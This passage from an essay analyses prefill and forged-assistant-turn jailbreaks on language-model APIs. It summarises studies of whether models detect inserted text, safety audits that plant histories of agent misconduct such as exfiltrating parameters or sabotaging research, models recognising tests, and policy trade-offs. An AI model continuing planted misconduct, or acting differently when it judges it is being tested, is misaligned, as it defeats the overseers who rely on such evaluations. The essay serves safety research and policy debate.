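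G. and Lindsey suggest that such a signal could support a defense against prefill jailbreaks. A provider might read it directly from the model's internal activity, without relying on the model's own account. However, their evidence for this comparison comes from one model and short prefills on subjects the model wouldn't have chosen. A forged turn on a subject the model was going to discuss anyway might leave no such mismatch.

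### Recognizing authorship in longer transcripts

Applications often give a model transcripts much longer than a question about video games. Wang and colleagues had six models fix software bugs and hold ordinary conversations, then showed each model its own transcripts and the others'. They asked each model, in four wordings, who had written the assistant turns. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across those wordings for four of the models.

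| Model | Software tasks | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% to 80% | 51% to 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% to 86% | 49% to 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% to 58% | 54% to 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% to 57% | 50% to 51% |

No model was good at noticing inserted text in both software tasks and conversations. Opus 4.5 could do well on software tasks but was close to guessing on conversations, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

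Some of the apparent recognition had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to say they had written a transcript if the bug fix in it worked. When the researchers showed Gemini a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it said it remembered the whole thinking process.

Formatting also helped models recognize transcripts they hadn't written. Inspect, the testing software the researchers used, had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The tags didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it hadn't written a message. On conversations, Opus 4.5's attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them.

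On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Its balanced accuracy was 54% with the researchers' original wording but rose to 86% when they explained how a prefill attack works and what signs to look for. The model could tell the transcripts apart fairly well, but the simpler question didn't reveal this.

The six models were hard to compare because they had produced different transcripts. Wang and colleagues therefore gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, sometimes replacing one assistant turn with text from another source, and asked each model how likely it was that the turn had been inserted or edited. Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced turn and one original, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini would do so 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

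### Why a model can't yet police its own transcript

Models' ability to notice tampering is only a safeguard if it works when nobody asks about it. Wang and colleagues also told the 14 models to continue the conversations, without hinting that anything might be wrong. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also reported that models rarely mention it unprompted.

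Models also do poorly when the planted text is harmful. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 1,085 harmful requests. The researchers wrote the start of each reply, called a prefill, let the model finish, and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. They took this question from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study in which some models could notice concepts planted in their internal activity.

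On average, the models said they had intended 25% of the replies in which the prefill had changed whether they refused. Qwen3-14B was best at distinguishing prefilled replies from normal ones, but it still said it had intended 13% of the prefilled ones. The answers depended on which question the researchers asked. When they asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill.

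Most of the recognition seems to come from the models' safety training. Nguyen and colleagues edited six models to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing. The edited models then labeled prefilled and normal replies as intended at almost the same rate. The original models had apparently inferred that a reply was unintended if it was something they would normally refuse to say. That inference wouldn't help the bicycle shop if a visitor rewrote the bot's last answer to promise a full refund, because models aren't trained to refuse refunds.

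With further training, Nguyen and colleagues taught models to answer the question about intention more accurately, but the models didn't improve on the question about tampering. Most of the trained models also became more vulnerable to prefill attacks. A provider therefore can't assume that a model that reports tampering more accurately is harder to exploit.

False alarms would be another problem in everyday use. In the test with everyday questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied writing 4% of its own earlier turns. If 10 out of 10,000 conversations contained a forged turn, a model with the same error rate that caught all ten would also raise about 400 false alarms.

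Even perfect detection wouldn't reveal why somebody had inserted the text. A forged offer to explain how to get through a bike lock is no more foreign to the model than a message from the shop's mechanic or an answer the shop has edited to remove a customer's address. The model would still have to judge whether continuing would do harm, and it can do that without identifying who wrote the text. Opus 4.5's results on serious questions suggest that declining to continue harmful text currently protects it better than detection does.

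### Why safety testers write the model's words

Some behavior is too rare to study by waiting for it. If a model started to sabotage a project in one session out of 10,000, a tester would need about 10,000 sessions to get one example of what it did next. The tester can instead write the start of the sabotage into the transcript and get an example in every session.

Automated audits use inserted text in this way. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, the investigator model worked from about 770 descriptions of worrying situations. It could write assistant turns and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. The smaller public version of the audit is called Petri.

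Other tests give a model a history of misconduct and check whether it carries on. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which AI agents committed misconduct such as copying out a model's parameters, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They cut each transcript just before a late act of misconduct and gave the model everything up to that point as its own history, along with the same tools. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models admitted that something had gone wrong in fewer than 10% of cases. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48%.

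The researchers then asked the models whether they had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 said no for 88% of the transcripts. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no genuine misconduct by Opus 4.5 for comparison. A model that tends to take credit for successes might also deny writing messages that show bad behavior, whether or not it wrote them.

If a model recognizes the history as planted, the test may not show what it would do after real misconduct. Suppose a model continues the misconduct 20% of the time when it takes the history for its own, and 2% of the time when it recognizes it as planted. If it recognizes 88% of planted histories, the test will measure 0.88 × 2% + 0.12 × 20%, or about 4%, and the developer will underestimate the risk by a factor of about five. This example assumes that recognition changes the model's behavior, which the 88% figure doesn't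 establish, since the researchers asked only after the model had replied. The test could also overestimate the risk if a model treats an obviously fake history as fiction and plays along.

Prefills can distort a test even if the model never reports them. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B became less certain about its next words when a prefill departed from the topic it would otherwise have chosen. A tester who uses such a prefill is studying the model in an unfamiliar state.

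Models can also recognize a test by things other than inserted text. When AISI showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one real and one from AISI's simulations, the model identified the simulation 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues recommend that testers measure detection and resistance separately and make inserted text more realistic. Testers can search the raw requests for hidden tags and imitate the model's own answers. Imitation nearly eliminated detection by Opus 4.5 in the preference test, but forgers can use the same method, so improving a test this way also shows them how to make inserted text harder to detect.

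### What outsiders lose when only the provider can prefill

Anthropic kept prefill for its own investigator after withdrawing it from the API. Outside researchers can still run many tests that begin with planted misconduct, but they can't write the start of the model's sentence and see how the model finishes it.

This has already affected research. For the preference experiment, Wang and colleagues needed models that would continue an unfinished reply, and only 23 of the 75 combinations of model and host they tried did so reliably. They tested Opus 4.6 with complete turns but not in that experiment, so the most detailed measurements of prefill awareness in a Claude model are for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

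Outsiders also can't check whether a new Claude model would recover after a harmful opening, and Anthropic's published scores don't show this, because many of them leave out behavior after a prefill. Recovery would matter if somebody stole the model's parameters and ran it themselves, though Anthropic could reasonably reply that it no longer matters for misuse by customers, who can't supply such an opening. Testing it would also help show whether the model's safety depends mainly on the first few words of a reply, as Qi and colleagues found in older models.

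Anthropic says prefill helps its own investigator only a little. Outside testers of Opus 4.6 were also short of time, which access to prefill would not have fixed. AISI had three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, gave no formal assessment, because the model said it was being tested so often that Apollo would have needed to develop lengthy new experiments. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, complained in a comment included in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* that outside testers got no time for meaningful tests.

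A provider could restore prefill for selected researchers only. Anthropic already gives some outsiders more access than customers get. For example, AISI tested a version of Opus 4.5 before its release as part of a continuing collaboration. Letting the same testers prefill replies would add little risk by comparison, especially if the provider logged the requests. Researchers without such an arrangement would still have to study prefill on older Claude models and open-weight models, and their findings may not apply to the newest Claude models.

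## The arguments for restricting and for permitting developer authorship

Much of the public argument about who may write a model's words has concerned prefill. In *evhub's Shortform*, evhub, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, asked forum readers what the company should do differently. Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested disabling prefill, which Anthropic still allowed at the time, and wrote that OpenAI had disabled it for safety even though "customers love the better steerability it offers".

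### The case for restriction

Sanders wanted to end prefill, Microsoft wants providers to sign histories or store them, and Anthropic restricts edits around Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation. None of them makes a complete argument for limiting what developers write, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. Models treat assistant turns as things they have said and should stand by.
2. Models therefore comply with more harmful requests when developers can write those turns.
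3. Honest developers can get what they need in other ways.
4. The API can close this route without abusers moving to another that works as well.

Abhinav Pola, who replied to Sanders, had tested how much the role labels matter. Pola gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions from a benchmark on hazardous biology, preceded by 100 invented exchanges. The model declined to answer 1.5% of the time when the exchanges used the API's user and assistant roles, and every time when plain-text labels marked the speakers instead.

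One objection is that this may reflect gaps in training more than any sense of commitment. Pola thought the model had learned to resist the plain-text version, and in earlier experiments it had sometimes replied that it could see the trick. If training can teach a model to distrust one format, it can probably teach the model to distrust the other. GPT-5.2, for example, usually declined to continue misconduct that researchers had planted in its history. The premise holds for many models, but a provider could make it false for its own models. Claude's uneven record on inserted turns suggests that this is hard to do once and for all.

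The best objection, which Sanders raised himself, is that prefill might not add much harm beyond what other jailbreaks already allow. A harmful answer also has to get past the provider's filters, and most of the published success rates measure the model without them. But forging a turn takes almost no skill, so preventing it should stop some people who wouldn't bother with a harder method, though nobody in the exchange estimated how many.

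Another commenter in the thread argued that AI companies shouldn't put resistance to jailbreaks ahead of other concerns, except as practice for future problems, and that disabling prefill wouldn't be useful practice. The commenter expected measures like this to reduce direct harm now but increase risk in the long term. This would be a serious objection to a defense that took a lot of work, but rejecting requests that end with an assistant message takes a provider little, so the objection depends mostly on what customers and researchers lose.

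**Can honest developers manage without prefill?** Structured output and clear instructions replace most uses of it. But *Don't Blame the Model*, an essay that O'Reilly republished, argues that when a developer knows how an answer has to start, relying on the model to start it that way is inefficient and risky. It also points out that the usual substitutes work badly for regenerating only part of an answer. Suppose the bicycle shop's bot writes a ten-step repair guide and step seven is wrong. With prefill, the shop can keep the first six steps and have the model continue from there. Without it, the shop has to ask for a replacement passage and fit it in, or regenerate the whole guide and risk new mistakes in the steps that were right.

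These losses are real but fairly small. The claim that the losses are small is much weaker for complete assistant turns, because developers have no good substitute for redacted replies and imported conversations. Someone could therefore accept the argument against prefill but reject the same argument against inserted turns.

**Would abusers use another route?** The argument for restriction depends most on the premise that they would not. If abusers can get the same answers another way, a restriction achieves nothing, even if the other three premises are true. There is also less evidence on this point than on the others.

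For inserted turns, results on GPT-4o suggest that a ban would prevent few harmful answers. Meng and colleagues' forged-turn attack succeeded on 53% of requests, compared with 48% for an older attack that needed only one user message. If everyone using the first attack switched to the second, a ban on forged turns would prevent (53 − 48) / 53, or about 9%, of the harmful answers the first attack produces. This estimate is rough because the two attacks also differed in other ways, and the gap may be wider on current models.

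The premise is more convincing for prefill. If developers can't write the first words of a reply, they can only ask for them, and the model can refuse. A block on prefill can also apply wherever the provider's model runs. For example, in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* (cormierjohn), a customer of the cloud data company Databricks reports getting the prefill error with Claude Opus 4.7.

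Abusers could still switch to a different provider. Sanders hoped that the major providers would encourage one another to disable prefill until all of them had, and warned that holdouts made it more likely that everyone would give up. Anthropic has since joined OpenAI in not allowing prefill, but several other providers documented it as a feature in 2025. Agreement among all providers looks unlikely, but agreement among the companies with the most capable closed models would still help, because abusers can't download those models.

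### The case for freedom

The O'Reilly essay argues that developers should have full control over assistant output, including the ability to prefill answers, stop them partway and branch them at will. It describes withholding these features as a policy choice, not a technical limitation. Its main argument is about reliability, which it also treats as a safety issue because developers increasingly use models in medicine and law, where a badly controlled answer can do damage.

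A broader argument for permitting developer authorship also has to address abuse. This is again a reconstruction, since none of these sources contains all of it. Developers already write the system prompt and decide what users see, so control over assistant turns adds little power. Usage policies and filters already apply to developers. Determined abusers can get the same power from an open-weight model, so restrictions mostly affect honest developers.

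**The developer already has control.** OpenAI comes closest to making this argument. It says it aims to give developers broad latitude, and it trusts the market to punish those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users. Market pressure can work when users want something different from the developer, but not when the developer personally wants the harmful answer and there are no other users to leave.

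Controlling the system prompt also doesn't give developers the same power as controlling assistant turns. A model can weigh an instruction against the provider's rules, but a forged assistant turn makes it look as if that decision has already been made. People wouldn't use forged turns as jailbreaks if they added no power.

The claim about what users see is much stronger. The bicycle shop can display any text under the bot's name without calling the model, so no rule about what the API accepts can guarantee that the model wrote what customers read. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind the model's behavior in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages API developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

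**Policies and filters apply to developers.** When Sanders asked Anthropic to disable prefill, someone replied, speaking for the company as "we," that Anthropic allowed it partly because it thought its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, were robust to prefill. The O'Reilly essay similarly argues that companies can screen for prefill attacks as they already do for other malicious prompts, though it concedes that prefill may greatly increase the opportunities for attack.

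Pola wasn't satisfied with Anthropic's answer. The company had invited people to try to break its classifiers, but according to Pola the test seemed to allow only one invented turn, while real attacks typically use hundreds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later, improved version that judges each reply in the context of the whole conversation, because earlier systems that looked at outputs in isolation had weaknesses. That should help with forged turns, since a reply that lists only quantities and temperatures may look harmless without the earlier turn that shows what they are for.

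Even so, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. Filters also cover some subjects much better than others, and Anthropic eventually withdrew prefill despite its confidence in them.

Usage policies work best on customers who have something to lose, such as the bicycle shop, which would lose its support bot. They have little effect on someone who expects to lose the account anyway. Anthropic prohibits unauthorized distillation in its terms, yet it describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts.

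One argument for permitting developer authorship is that abusers can already get complete control over the transcript by using an open-weight model. This argument gets weaker as the gap between closed and open models widens, because an abuser who switches gives up whatever only the closed model can do. That may not matter for a phone scam script, but it could matter a great deal for help with a difficult cyberattack.

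The argument that people can use an open-weight model instead also does not answer Anthropic's stated reason for restricting edits at all. Anthropic says a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing the conversation before a reasoning block. Someone who wants to train a model on Claude's reasoning can't get that reasoning from an open-weight model.

**Restrictions burden honest developers.** This is well supported for prefill. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* (ProAndMax), a developer complains that Anthropic removed prefill without a deprecation period, which is a problem for anyone with prefills scattered through their code. The change also caused failures in agent software such as Agno.

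Better notice would have avoided much of this, so it counts more against how Anthropic made the change than against the change itself. The strongest objection, though, is that counting the people affected doesn't show whether a restriction is worthwhile. A restriction can inconvenience thousands of honest developers for every abuser it stops and still be worthwhile if the abuser would have done enough damage.

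### What the disagreement depends on

A simple inequality shows how the two arguments fit together. Let p be the share of developers who would use forged turns or prefill to cause harm, H the average harm each would do, d the share of that harm the restriction prevents, and c the average cost to each of the other developers. The restriction is worthwhile if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × c

Suppose, hypothetically, that one developer in 10,000 is an abuser and the restriction costs each of the others $200 in programming time. The restriction then has to prevent more than about $2 million in harm per abuser to be worthwhile. If it prevents 80% of the harm, each abuser would have to do about $2.5 million in damage on average to justify it. If it prevents only 9%, the figure is about $22 million.

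That premise matters so much because the value of d depends on whether abusers have another route. The average harm is even harder to estimate. Most abusers probably do very little damage, and a few might do an enormous amount. A policy that stops casual abusers but not skilled ones could therefore have a high success rate and still prevent little harm.

The inequality leaves out trust. In June 2026, Anthropic angered AI researchers by silently limiting what Claude Fable 5 would do for them. The dispute shows how customers may react to restrictions, although it wasn't about transcripts. Fortune (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, as saying the episode strengthened the argument that companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behavior. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation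 reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have.

Limits on developer authorship could draw the same suspicion, because they also serve providers' commercial interests. Anthropic's check on edited history protects its models from imitation, and OpenAI lists competitive reasons among its grounds for hiding reasoning. The safety reasons can still be valid, but these commercial interests make it important for a provider to say what it is restricting and why. Rejecting a prefill with an error message that identifies the problem is more transparent than silently ignoring it.

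### Six policies

One possible policy is to label developer-written turns so that the model can distinguish them from turns it generated. If developers add the labels themselves, a forger could leave them out, so reliable labeling depends on the provider signing its model's turns.

The model would also need training to treat a labeled turn as a record of what the customer may have read, not as its own promise. Labels also complicate authority. If the bicycle shop's employee approves a refund during a human takeover, a label naming the shop as the author might reasonably give the approval a developer's authority. But then developers could also give orders through assistant turns, and so could visitors if the application relies on a copy of the history in the browser. It would be safer to give labeled turns no authority.

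The second is to give vetted customers wider rights. A provider could, for example, lift its ban on prefill for them and keep it for everyone else. Lambert proposes something similar for AI research, saying that Anthropic should have created a program to give outside researchers access without the safeguards. The commenter who opposed Sanders thought that combining strong protection against jailbreaks with giving researchers access to models that don't refuse probably passed an ordinary cost-benefit test.

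This policy has a weakness by Lambert's own reasoning. He argues that science depends on many independent people evaluating each other's ideas and can't advance only inside one organization. A provider that chooses who may test its models could exclude its harshest critics, or people without a well-known employer. An outside body could do the vetting, but the provider would have to accept its choices.

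The O'Reilly essay suggests separating customers differently, by offering a more advanced API alongside the simple one. OpenAI and Google each already run two APIs. This would suit developers who want more control, but a separate API doesn't keep out abusers unless the provider also checks who uses it.

| Policy | Abuse it stops | Abuse it leaves | Product cost | Who uses it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
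| Full freedom | None by itself | Forged turns and prefill, subject to training and filters | None | Anyone running an open-weight model; DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba came close in 2025 |
| Labeled developer-written turns | Forgeries that work because the model takes them for its own words | Forgeries the model follows despite the label | Small for developers; the provider has to sign turns and train the model | No major provider for text; Google's placeholder for imported tool calls is similar |
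| Ban on prefill only | Fixed openings to a reply | Forged complete turns | Exact continuation, partial regeneration, some broken agents | Anthropic on Claude 4.6 and later; OpenAI, according to Sanders |
| Prefill for vetted customers only | Prefill by anonymous customers | Forged complete turns; prefill from a dishonest or stolen account | Applications, delays, and exclusion of some small developers | No public program for prefill; Anthropic gives AISI early access to models |
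| Signed turns only | Forged and edited turns | Imitations in user messages, hostile system prompts, genuine turns obtained by persuasion | Redaction, imports and custom summaries become difficult | Anthropic for reasoning and Google for recent tool calls; neither for visible text |
| Server-held history only | Forged and edited turns, and deletion of recent ones | The same as for signed turns | Developers depend on the provider for storage, deletion and export | ChatGPT and Copilot; optional in major APIs, which also accept full histories from developers |

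The policies can be combined. For example, a provider could ban prefill, label developer-written turns, and let vetted researchers do without both restrictions.

### Hard cases

Full freedom lets an honest developer do everything in the first six cases below. The table shows what happens under the other policies, assuming that the provider verifies its labels and that strict signing or storage prevents developers from writing their own assistant turns.

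| Case | Labeled turns | Ban on prefill | Prefill if vetted | Signed turns only | Server-held history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed greeting | Works | Works | Works | Provider has to approve it | Provider has to approve it |
| Secret deleted from history | Works | Works | Works | Later turns become invalid | Needs a deletion feature |
| Switch of provider | Works | Works | Works | Needs mutual trust | Needs an import feature |
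| Companion character | Works | No guaranteed first line | Works if vetted | No written turns | No written turns |
| Filter that rewrites a reply | Works | Works | Works | Only if the provider runs it | Only if the provider runs it |
| Safety researcher | Label reveals the test | No prefill | Works if vetted | Can't plant anything | Can't plant anything |
| Fabricated exchange | Provider can check | No help | No help | Provider can check | Provider can check |

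A strict signing rule would reject the shop's fixed greeting, which asks for an order number. That would be absurd, and the provider could avoid it by approving the greeting once. The shop would submit the greeting, the provider would run its filters on it and return a signature, and the shop would use the signed text in every conversation. This would work for any short text that never changes, but not for messages that include a customer's name or the date, unless the provider also approved templates with blanks to fill in.

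A developer who deletes a secret, such as a card number, from the conversation history has a very good reason to edit, and the law may require the deletion. But the model's later reasoning may contain the same number, and because Anthropic encrypts that reasoning, the developer can only remove whole blocks of it. Full freedom to edit the visible text wouldn't solve this. A provider could offer to find and delete the secret inside the reasoning, but the developer would have to tell the provider what to look for.

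Conversations imported from another provider are the biggest obstacle to any strict rule. If a provider accepts them unsigned, it will also accept forgeries, but rejecting them makes it hard for customers to switch providers.

Labeling the earlier model's replies is a reasonable compromise, because the new model needs a record of what the customer read, but that record doesn't need to present the replies as its own. Even a switch between one company's models loses some information. When a Claude model refuses and a fallback model answers in its place, the fallback can't read the first model's reasoning. Developers also have to keep the full history, since Anthropic warns that some models don't accept system messages sent partway through a conversation. If a developer removes these messages for one model and forgets to restore them for the next, the API may treat the omission as an edit.

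Anthropic once recommended prefill for companion characters, but apps can tolerate losing a guaranteed first line. Barring developers from supplying complete assistant turns would do more damage, because a companion app might write the character's first few messages to establish a personality, or let users rewrite a reply that seemed out of character.

Someone could also rewrite replies to lead the character step by step toward something harmful. The API can't distinguish this from harmless rewriting by checking who wrote the turn, since the user wrote it in both cases. Labels in the model's input would at least show that the character's apparent willingness came from the user. The provider would still need to filter the content, and it should apply the same limits to a fictional character's replies as to any others.

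Suppose the shop's own software removes an insult or a competitor's name from the bot's reply before the customer sees it. If the API accepted only the original reply in the transcript, the model would continue the conversation from text the customer never read. The provider could run the filter itself and sign the edited version, but the shop may have rules that the provider doesn't support.

A filter that edits replies immediately is much easier to accommodate under Anthropic's current check than a cleanup at the end of the day, because each reasoning block depends on what came before it. If the shop rewrites a reply before sending the next request, later reasoning will already be based on the new wording. That should pass the check, although Anthropic generally advises returning assistant turns unchanged. If the shop rewrites the same reply ten turns later, the reasoning in between no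 longer matches what came before it.

Labeling developer-written text works well for most honest uses, but it works badly for a safety researcher who plants misconduct in a transcript, because the test depends on the model treating that misconduct as its own. Strict signing would prevent the test entirely.

Vetted access fits this case best because the researchers are few and their purpose is easy to describe. It would have to remove labels as well as permit prefill. The remaining difficulty, which Lambert raises, is that the company being tested shouldn't have complete control over who tests it.

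One argument for restricting developer authorship is that people can publish fabricated exchanges as a model's words. For example, someone could write an assistant turn in which the model praises a dictator, send it to the model with a follow-up question, and post the result. The model's last reply is real, which makes the exchange more convincing. But a forger doesn't need an API, because anyone can type a fake conversation into an image editor. Restrictions on developers would therefore stop only the most elaborate fakes.

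Solving this problem requires a way to prove that an exchange is real. With a stored copy or keyed signatures, the public would have to trust the provider, which has an interest in denying an embarrassing answer. Public signatures would avoid that conflict of interest, but only when people chose to publish them. An exchange without a signature might be fake, or a genuine screenshot from someone who never saved the signature.
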